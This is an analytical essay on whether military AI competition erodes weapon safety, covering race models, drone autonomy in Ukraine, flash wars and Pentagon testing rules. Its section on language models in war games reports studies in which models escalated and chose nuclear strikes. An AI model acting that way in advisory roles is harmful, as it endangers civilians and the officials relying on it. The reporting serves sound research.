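The rules gave players a strong incentive to take a small risk. In a nine-round game, two players who always played safe would get 59 points each. If one of them instead made a single unsafe move, that player would win the race with 110.4 points. In the 60% group, that player's risk of a setback would be less than 7%. But if both players made only unsafe moves, they could expect about 27 points each, less than half of what they would have got by playing safe.

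Players chose the unsafe move 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict unsafe choices either. The researchers added the 10% group after the first results surprised them.

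They then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that players copied their opponents. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just made one, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. The effect was smaller in the analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. There it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

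The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker. The data fit the idea but don't establish it. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one more step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about 34%, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left the player's first move out of the analysis (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with those further ahead taking more risks.

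Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. The players were risking a few pounds of their own winnings, and nobody else could get hurt. A general deciding whether to field a weapon has advisers, rules and much more time, and may be risking other people's lives.

### Faults that endanger the army itself

In the race models, every precaution slows a team down. But much of what makes a weapon safe also makes it useful. A drone that confuses friend and foe is of little use in close fighting, and soldiers may refuse to use a weapon they don't trust. Because testing for such faults improves the weapon, an army would want to do some of it however close its rival was.

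Fear of harming its own side can stop a state from using a weapon. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, mention the argument that states have seldom used biological weapons because they would be quite likely to infect themselves.

But danger to its own side doesn't always make an army cautious. In a version of Stafford and colleagues' model where a failure hurts only the state that caused it, states still took more risk than they would have without a rival. They point out that during the Second World War, when the American military was introducing new aircraft very quickly, aviation accidents in the United States killed more than 15,000 people. A military in that position may be making a reasonable choice between two dangers to its own people, since waiting for better-tested aircraft could get even more of them killed.

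Another difference is that both sides in an arms race can field their weapons, not just the winner, and either side's can go wrong. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed the loser's technology, as well as the winner's, to cause a disaster in their model, the race became more dangerous. A state's own precautions protect it less if its rival may cause the disaster anyway, so it has less reason to take them.

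Competition could also make weapons safer in a way that these models leave out. A government worried about a rival may spend more on test ranges, simulators and engineers, and so finish the same tests in less time. If it instead spent the extra money on buying ten times as many drones, without adding testers, the effect would be the opposite.

### Harm that falls on other people

An army has less reason to prevent harm to outsiders, such as civilians, than harm to its own soldiers. Suppose an army has a new drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself, and it can either field the drone now or test it for another year. If it doesn't wait, faults that the tests would have caught will kill 20 of its own soldiers and 150 civilians. Having the drone a year early would save 15 of its soldiers if no rival is close to having one, and 100 if a rival is.

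| Effect of fielding the drone a year early (invented figures, in lives) | No close rival | Close rival |
|---|---|---|
| Own soldiers saved by having the drone | +15 | +100 |
| Own soldiers killed by its faults | −20 | −20 |
| Balance for the army | −5 | +80 |
| Civilians killed by its faults | −150 | −150 |
| Balance for soldiers and civilians together | −155 | −70 |

Without a close rival, the army tests the drone to protect its own soldiers, and civilians benefit from that caution. With a close rival, the army fields the drone at once because having it a year sooner is now worth more, even though the drone is no safer. Fielding it early benefits the army on balance, but not everyone affected. The table leaves out enemy soldiers, whose deaths the army would probably count as a benefit.

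Real armies give civilians some weight because of the laws of war, pressure from allies and the public, and their own consciences. Suppose this army treats the death of a civilian as a fraction w of the loss of one of its soldiers. It would still favor fielding early if 80 is more than 150 × w, or w is below about 0.53. So it would go ahead if it cared a third as much about civilians as about its own soldiers, but wait if it cared two thirds as much.

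The army itself can also lose from the race. Suppose its rival has the same choice, and that whichever side fields its drone first saves 100 of its own soldiers, while the other side loses 100 more. If both field their drones early, these effects cancel out, and each side loses 20 soldiers to faults. Both would have done better to test for another year. But each side does better by fielding early, whatever the other does. If the other waits, it saves a net 80 soldiers, and if the other also fields early, it loses 20 soldiers instead of 100. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

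Faults that harm civilians are also harder to find. When a drone destroys a vehicle on its own side, the army is likely to notice and investigate. If the drone hits a family car far behind enemy lines, the army may record it as a successful strike on a truck. An army learning from combat may therefore correct the faults that endanger its soldiers much faster than those that endanger civilians.

Starting an unwanted war is a different kind of external harm, because it would also hurt the army's own country. Stafford and colleagues imagine AI software that wrongly concludes from intelligence reports that an attack is coming and recommends striking first. A government has strong reasons to prevent that, but it may still do too little, because much of the damage would fall on its rival and on neutral countries. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same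 reasoning to AI companies, each of which bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In Gan's model, restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

### Software that rivals cannot inspect

The army in the invented example knew whether it had a close rival, but a real army often has to guess. If a close rival exists, fielding the drone early gains the army 80 lives. If not, fielding it early loses 5. If p is the probability that a close rival exists, fielding early saves lives on average when 80 × p is more than 5 × (1 − p), or when p is above about 6%. The army would therefore finish its tests only if it were at least about 94% sure that it had no close rival.

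Different figures would give a different threshold, but it will be low whenever falling behind a strong rival would be much worse than hurrying unnecessarily. Planners who think this way will act on the worst plausible case even when they consider it unlikely. Hegseth's willingness to accept imperfect alignment reflects the same reasoning, which could also lead armed forces to skip tests, as Scharre warned.

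A state can't easily reassure its rival, because photographs of its drones don't show whether they wait for a person's approval or pick their own targets. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that checking compliance with limits on such weapons would mean inspecting their software, which adversaries have reason not to share. An inspector who studied the code that recognises tanks might learn how to disguise a tank from it. Even a state that showed its rival everything could install different software the next day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also considers it unlikely that competing governments would give each other enough access for meaningful checks.

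States have made serious mistakes about their rivals' strength even with weapons that are much easier to count than AI systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Fear of a hidden lead helps explain why the United States hurried, but not the whole build-up, since the Americans had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after they learned that they were ahead.

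Better information doesn't always calm a race either. When the Soviet Union showed its capability by launching the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, the United States sped up a satellite programme it had neglected. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information can also make a race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ at 2, there is no risk of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each also knows the other's, because a leading team that can see a rival close behind will cut its precautions.

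Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that this last increase depends on how much luck affects the outcome. In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. When they changed the model so that a small lead only slightly improved a state's chances of winning, states gained less by cutting corners on safety, and open information became safer than secrecy. Luck plays a large part in war, which suggests that openness would often help, but nobody has measured how decisive a small lead in military AI would be.

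Secrecy also prevents armed forces from seeing and responding to a rival's caution. The players in the experiment could see each other's moves, and were more likely to play safe after their opponent had done so. An army that spends another six months testing its targeting software can't count on that response, because its rival can't see the tests and may not believe an announcement about them. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar problem among AI companies. The longer a company can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is for both to keep to a safe pace.

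## Why does competition shift decisions from people to machines?

An army in a hurry can save time on testing, and it can save time on every attack by letting software make decisions that a person used to make. Armed forces generally don't want to hand over these decisions. Scharre told Rodriguez that senior American officers strongly believe in keeping people "in the loop", although official policy does not require it. But jamming, large numbers of drones and the need to react quickly can each make a person's involvement a disadvantage, and an army that keeps people involved anyway may lose to one that doesn't.

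### Jamming

A pilot flies a typical attack drone in Ukraine by radio, watching video from its camera and sending back steering commands. The enemy can drown out those signals with a jammer, a transmitter that makes noise on the same frequencies. Jammers are usually near what they protect, so the pilot often loses the video just before the drone would hit its target.

One remedy is to have the drone finish the attack alone. The pilot marks a target while the link still works, and software on the drone then keeps the target in view and steers towards it. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the software could recognise targets from about a kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres. Long-range drones can also navigate without satellites by comparing the roads and rivers below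 with stored images (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026).

CSIS reports that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with companies that make such equipment, so its figures may overstate the benefit. The hit rate without autonomous guidance may also have been higher. According to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that manually flown drones hit 30–50% of the time. If so, autonomous guidance would roughly double the hit rate instead of multiplying it by five. Even a doubling gives militaries a strong reason to let drones guide themselves over the last kilometre.

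Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military aimed to have AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. Later reports suggest that use has grown. The military news site Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for mid-range ones. By September 2026, Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 Hornets, a single AI-guided model, in three months (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*).

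When a pilot picks a drone's target, the software only carries out the pilot's choice, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon. CSIS found in 2025 that people still decided whether to attack. But software that can follow a tank after a pilot points it out would need fairly little added to look for one itself. Rozouvan describes the Hornet's optical system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, though this doesn't show how often Ukrainian crews let it choose the target.

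Some drones can resist jamming while staying under a pilot's control to the end. They trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the video and the commands, which no jammer can interrupt. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that cable-controlled drones now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But a cable is impractical for a Hornet, which can fly more than 200 km, or for a submarine on a long patrol. Seawater also blocks most radio signals, which Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, give as a reason why navies have made autonomous submarines a priority.

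### More drones than people can direct

Even with a perfect link, a pilot can steer only one attack drone at a time. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) reports that Ukraine wants to increase its launches from about 300 long-range drones a day to 1,000. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia and cannot easily find three times as many skilled pilots. Autonomous features help here too, because soldiers can learn to use a self-guided drone in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS.

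If software flies the drones, a person can still approve each attack, but has less time to judge each one as the number of drones grows. Suppose 300 drones each find a possible target every ten minutes, and an officer needs 30 seconds to examine one. That makes 30 targets a minute, enough to keep 15 officers busy without a break. A single officer would have two seconds for each, which is too short for much judgement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that "human-in-the-loop" is already coming to mean a person who presses "go" with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why.

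The problem gets worse if the drones cooperate. Scharre pointed out to Rodriguez that armies have platoons, companies and battalions because nobody can command 10,000 soldiers directly. He compared a large swarm of drones to a football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls. Software could coordinate all the drones at once, so that they attack from several directions and adjust as the enemy moves, while a human commander would be more like a coach on the sidelines.

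Swarms of this kind are still some way off. The Pentagon flew 103 tiny drones together in 2016, but in 2025 CSIS found only small-scale experiments in Ukraine. But the fear of a rival's swarm is already having an effect. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has predicted that autonomous weapons will make the battlefield "totally ruthless" by 2027, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* presents that date as a deadline for beating Russia to the technology.

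### The cost of waiting for approval

A missile that flies at 700 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar 20 km away will arrive in less than 30 seconds. Several may come at once, which is why navies have had automatic defences such as Phalanx since at least the 1980s. Ukraine has a similar reason to automate the small drones it uses to intercept Russian attack drones. A deputy defence minister said that engineers had partly built such a system, but developers were wary of relying entirely on AI (BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*).

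Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that an armed drone that decides for itself will beat one that has to wait for its pilot's command, because even the delay on the radio link can matter. They quote Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-in-command, who said in 2016 that the United States would not give machines the authority to kill and would delegate only tasks too fast for human reactions, such as electronic warfare. But Work conceded that a rival might be more willing to delegate, and that the Pentagon would then have to decide how to compete.

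An army that lets machines decide when to fire shoots first if its enemy still leaves that decision to people. If both sides delegate, neither gains an advantage and both have given up some control. The race to field weapons early traps rivals in the same way. The pressure to delegate is much weaker when the target can't shoot back or escape. A bridge will still be there in ten minutes, so an army gains little by striking it without an officer's approval.

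### How a clash could escalate by itself

Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed drones that may return fire. One drone mistakes a flare for a missile and shoots at the boat that launched the flare. The drones guarding the boat shoot back, and both sides' software sends reinforcements. Within a minute dozens of drones are fighting, and the officers on each side know only that the enemy has attacked. Apart from the first mistake, all the software works as its designers intended. Neither navy could have found the problem in its own trials, because it didn't have the other's software to test against.

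Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the flash crashes in financial markets. In the best-known case, in May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Defense One (2015) attributes the crash to automated trading programs that reacted to one another too fast for people to intervene. Regulators afterwards improved their circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent.

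In some ways war is more dangerous than the comparison with stock trading suggests. A stock exchange can stop all its traders at once because they have agreed to its rules, but no authority can make two armies pause. An army could program its own weapons to cease fire after a set time, but it would be defenseless if the enemy's kept firing. A sunken ship is also a permanent loss, whereas share prices can recover.

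In other ways war is safer. A computer can sell a million shares in a second without moving anything, but drones have to fly to their targets and they run out of ammunition. The clash in the strait might be over in minutes, and it would become a war only if leaders ordered more forces into it. They would be angry and poorly informed, but they would have hours to decide rather than milliseconds. Cyberattacks have no such physical limits, which is one reason Scharre expects AI to move fastest there. Researchers can study past flash crashes in markets, but there has never been a flash war. Crews have rarely let ship defences fire by themselves in combat, so the record of those systems is weak evidence of how likely a flash war is.

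The standard example of what a person can add is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who was on duty in 1983 when the early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and he correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine.

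Petrov relied on his understanding of how a country would start a nuclear war, which was not in the sensor data. An AI system might lack that understanding, since its designers would have to train it on simulated attacks. But this is only one case, and it is famous because it ended well. Other people in his position might have believed the warning. Petrov also had minutes to think. A sailor with 30 seconds before a missile hits has much less chance to notice that something is odd, so keeping a person in charge offers less protection when the pressure to automate is greatest.

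### Language models in war games

Bad advice from software can also make a crisis more likely to become a war. American national security agencies have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Several groups of researchers have tested the advice such models produce.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which copies of one model governed eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in some form, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2,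 are now long out of date.

One weakness of that study is its lack of human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with human experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models became more aggressive when the researchers asked them directly for a decision instead of having them act out a discussion among advisers.

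Small changes to the instructions can also make a model escalate less. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's game with a small model that had little safety training. When they told it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. One small model is weak evidence for that conclusion, and if fewer than 50 extra words can make a model escalate less, it may be just as easy to make it escalate more.

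In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and in two other games GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, which the game's simulated accidents turned into all-out war.

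Time pressure seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report results that look much milder in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models, again including GPT-5.2, 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8–22% of answers.

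Part of the gap arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns. If a model had an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, it would use one in about 28% of games. Payne's figures are still more than twice that, perhaps because his models faced an opponent that also escalated.

For an officer seeking advice, the models' inconsistency may be as worrying as their aggression. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model's answers were a mix of nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. An officer who asks only once will not notice the inconsistency. The models also recommended nuclear options three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the United States. This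 difference isn't necessarily a fault, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and the study had no human answers for comparison.

None of these studies tested the software that guides drones, and no government has said it will let a chatbot launch missiles. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. The more immediate risk is that tired officials with little time will accept a model's recommendation without asking whether it would produce the same one if asked again.

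### Wars without soldiers

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons could make war more likely even if they work as intended. Governments lose support at home when their soldiers die in a war. If machines do the fighting, fewer soldiers die, and leaders may choose war where they would once have held back. A strong country could invade a weak one without much protest from its own citizens, and two strong countries might get into more small clashes, any of which could escalate. Better engineering would not reduce this risk, because more capable weapons can replace more soldiers. There could be more wars, and more deaths in total, even if each war killed fewer civilians.

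They also expect weaker countries to adapt. A country that can't hurt an invader by killing its soldiers may turn to terrorism or assassination. Having fewer people on the battlefield would also mean fewer witnesses to war crimes.

The argument is plausible, but it applies to remote control as well as to autonomy. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of remotely controlled ground robots and drones, and no infantry. Autonomy could let an army without enough pilots send thousands of machines. Governments also have other reasons to avoid war, including the expense, sanctions and the enemy's retaliation, and soldiers' deaths don't restrain every government equally. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses.

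### The case for autonomy, and for keeping control

Fighting with fewer casualties and at lower cost helps defenders too. CSIS describes getting soldiers out of direct combat as the Ukrainian military's central aim, and as necessary for survival against a much larger army. If a small country can defend itself with machines, its neighbour has less reason to expect an easy victory. Scharre told Rodriguez that Ukraine had used drone boats costing a few tens of millions of dollars to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. Drones overhead also make it hard to gather troops for a surprise attack. Scharre thought AI could make war more or less likely, because it also makes a rival's strength harder to judge, and a government that overrates its own software may start a war and lose it.

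Supporters of autonomous weapons also expect them to fight more carefully. Altmann and Sauer, who are critics, report the argument that a machine can hold its fire until it is sure because it feels no fear and has no need to protect itself. The hit rates from Ukraine are some evidence that software improves aim, but people chose the targets, so the rates don't show whether software would choose them well.

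Horowitz doubts that armed forces will hand their most dangerous decisions to machines. Leaders want to control how far a war goes, and officers distrust systems that they can't fully test. American policy in 2022 required a person to take part in every step critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control such weapons. Software that spotted a launch sooner might even help by giving leaders more time to think. Horowitz expects the temptation to automate to be greatest in countries that fear losing their nuclear forces to a first strike, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan.

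These reasons for caution are strongest for nuclear weapons, because losing control of one missile may lead to the destruction of the country that owns it. They are much weaker for small drones. A platoon commander whose drones keep losing their radio link has good reason to let them continue without an operator, and risks much less if one hits the wrong vehicle.

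## Have weapons become less safe in practice?

The most direct test of the safety claim would be to compare accident rates before and after rivals began to compete. No such rates are public for autonomous weapons, and they would be hard to collect because armies keep their failures secret and accidents are hard to count during a battle. It is easier to find out whether governments have weakened the checks meant to catch dangerous weapons, and what went wrong in the few accidents that outsiders know about. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, because a government can drop a test that never caught anything, and weapons killed the wrong people long before the AI arms race. A rival's progress may lead to weaker checks or accidents, but so may the urgency of a war, an ordinary mistake or a wish to save money.

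### What the Pentagon requires

The United States publishes its rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, the policy whose first version Scharre's team wrote in 2012. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to make sure that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over a weapon's attacks, but it does not require a person to approve each one. Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how an army uses the weapon.

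The armed forces must also test a weapon's hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request instructions from an operator. Operators must be able to see its status and switch off its functions. If the weapon changes, for instance because its software has learned from new data, it must be tested again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a short guide for members of Congress.

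Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The Pentagon's head of policy and the second-highest-ranking military officer take part in both reviews. A weapon with an autonomous mode needs this approval even if it also has a safer mode, so an American manufacturer could not avoid review by adding a switch like the one on the Korean sentry robots.

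Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. The main exemption covers weapons that defend a base, or a vehicle or ship with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. A person must supervise them, and they must fire at objects such as missiles rather than at people. Phalanx is an example. A weapon that attacks only what a person has selected is also exempt, and the directive does not apply to cyberweapons or mines.

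It can even be hard to tell whether a person has selected the target, because the Pentagon lets people select a "specific target group" as well as a single target. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the brigade's officers or the software chose those targets.

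The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

It is unclear how often the senior review has been used. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense reported a Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had ever had to go through it, either because nobody had proposed one that needed the review or because every such weapon had received a waiver. Later statements were more ambiguous. Tan wrote in July 2026 that there had been no reports of the United States deploying a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon had not explicitly said that it had none. The Pentagon was reportedly developing some weapons that might qualify,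 including armed jet skis. If the review has hardly ever applied, weakening it would not explain any past accident, but could matter a great deal for weapons now close to entering service.

### An order to rewrite the rules

Trump's order of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year from then on. A new version may have replaced the 2023 text by now, but it is not established whether one has, or whether it is stricter or looser.

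Trump gave competition with other countries as one of his reasons for the order as a whole, which is some of the best evidence that rivalry can put safety rules under pressure. However, revising the rules quickly doesn't necessarily weaken them. The 2023 revision strengthened the requirements for testing and review, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Tan wanted the next revision to settle cases like the scattered tanks.

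Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, was worried about the speed. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians. Allies might respond by closing their bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident by tricking a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry.

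Gallego's last point adds deliberate attacks to the race models in which a careless developer risks a chance accident. An enemy who knows that a weapon's designers skipped some tests will look for the faults they missed. A fault that would have appeared once in 10,000 random encounters could then appear whenever the enemy chose to trigger it.

A Senate committee has since approved its own limits on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

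### A smaller testing office

The directive also depends on staff to carry out its checks, and the Pentagon now has fewer staff to do this. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The office is independent of the services that buy the weapons, so it has less reason to overlook faults. Under Directive 3000.09 it oversees testing standards for autonomous weapons, approves test plans for the largest programmes, and judges whether the weapons it monitors have met the standards.

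In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office, which employed 94 people as well as contractors, to shrink to 46 people, made up of 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive. His memo described some of the office's work as redundant and not required by law, and estimated that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. That is more than $6 million for each of the 48 posts cut, so most of the savings would presumably have to come from contractors and other spending on tests.

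Hegseth also argued that the unnecessary work made it harder to get good weapons to the troops quickly, but the memo applied to all weapons and did not single out AI. The administration was cutting staff across the government that spring. Budget policy explains the memo better than an AI arms race does, though a general wish to move faster clearly contributed.

The effect on weapon safety is still unknown. The army, navy and air force run most tests themselves, and they still have reasons to find faults that would endanger their own troops. The independent office matters most when a service doesn't want to learn of problems with a weapon it has already paid for. With half the staff, the office must monitor fewer weapons or monitor them less closely. Its workload may also grow as the Pentagon sets up the Autonomous Warfare Command and buys weapons whose software changes often enough to need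 repeated testing.

### When delay counts as a risk

A separate set of orders concerns defences against drones. Unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, reportedly sometimes in coordinated swarms. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to speed up its approval of counter-drone equipment. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that officials who handle requests for this equipment must now treat delays as operational risks.

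In the order, Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to help create a single approval process for connecting equipment to military networks, so that systems that had already passed their tests could get permission within days or weeks instead of months. He gave the chief information officer 30 days to find ways to speed up requests to use radio frequencies. A joint task force would keep a common store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for all safety reviews of counter-drone weapons.

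Some of this could save time without making anything more dangerous. If ten bases want the same jammer, for example, one good study of its hazards may be better than ten hurried ones. Giving quick network access to equipment that engineers have already tested also seems reasonable.

The treatment of delay is more worrying. Under a corrected version of the order, dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). If an official refuses to approve a jammer because it might interfere with airliners' navigation, the refusal is recorded as a risk, even if it prevented a crash. This gives officials who want a clean record a reason to approve the jammer.

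The corrected version also changed the legal checks. It dropped a sentence saying that a deputy general counsel would help to coordinate a "fielding review", and it sends completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser before they reach the Pentagon's lawyers. The changes may be only administrative, because a footnote describes them as removing references to a particular lawyer's post, but the reviews now pass through an organisation whose spokesman describes its job as removing barriers. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the reason for the changes.

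Many counter-drone weapons would not need the senior review under Directive 3000.09, because they defend bases and fire at objects rather than people. Their main safeguard is the ordinary safety review process, which Hegseth wants to speed up. The orders cover bases and critical infrastructure inside the United States, where a stray interceptor could land on a town.

Hegseth hurried because of small drones, which he called "the defining threat of our time". He was responding to a present danger more than racing to match a rival's AI, although the two overlap, because better drones make armies want better defences.

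### The cost of fielding weapons late

Defence officials reply that slow approvals kill people too. When a counter-drone weapon is delayed, people go without its protection until it arrives. Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, the task force's spokesman, told Vincent that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

In early 2005, Marines in Iraq urgently requested heavily armoured trucks that could survive roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make buying them a top priority until 2007, and in the meantime troops kept dying in less protected vehicles. A testing office that had held up those trucks to look for minor faults would have done more harm than good.

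The argument is strongest for equipment that protects people from something that is already killing them. It is weaker for an offensive weapon that an army could do without for another year, and weaker still if the weapon's faults would mostly harm civilians. The cause of the delay also matters. Three months of trials may reveal that a weapon fires at ambulances, while three months of waiting for paperwork makes nobody safer. By recording both kinds of delay as a "risk of inaction", the Pentagon makes it harder for its leaders to tell useful delays from useless ones.

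### Old safety standards and new AI models

Even when no one skips a test, standards can also fall if people change what it takes to pass. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that this is happening as armed forces adopt foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of AI companies.

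In engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming people, the environment or, in a military, its own equipment. Engineers start with a limit on acceptable risk and must then show that the system stays within it. American researchers developed these methods for nuclear technology during the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had helped to develop the Hiroshima bomb, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should estimate the risks but not decide which ones the public must bear.

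Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations now decide how much risk from military AI is acceptable, because there is no agreed limit. These groups also use engineering terms such as "safety case" more loosely than engineers do. A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In AI, "safety" often means that a model follows people's intentions, but a model could do that very well and still be too unreliable to pick targets. Khlaaf and Myers West call this change "safety revisionism" and argue that AI companies use a supposed arms race with China to justify it.

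They also argue that military AI is not safe enough just because it makes no more mistakes than an average person, since software fails in different and less predictable ways. If 100 tired analysts each mistake one bus in 50 for a troop carrier, they will usually be wrong about different buses, and a colleague may notice, but 100 copies of the same program will all be wrong about the same bus.

The United States developed strict methods for nuclear safety during its arms race with the Soviet Union, so competition does not necessarily lower safety standards. But Starr's limit applied to power stations, and in the same years the American government exposed its own soldiers and citizens to radioactive fallout from weapon tests. This suggests that the rivalry damaged safety more in the weapons programme than in civilian nuclear power.

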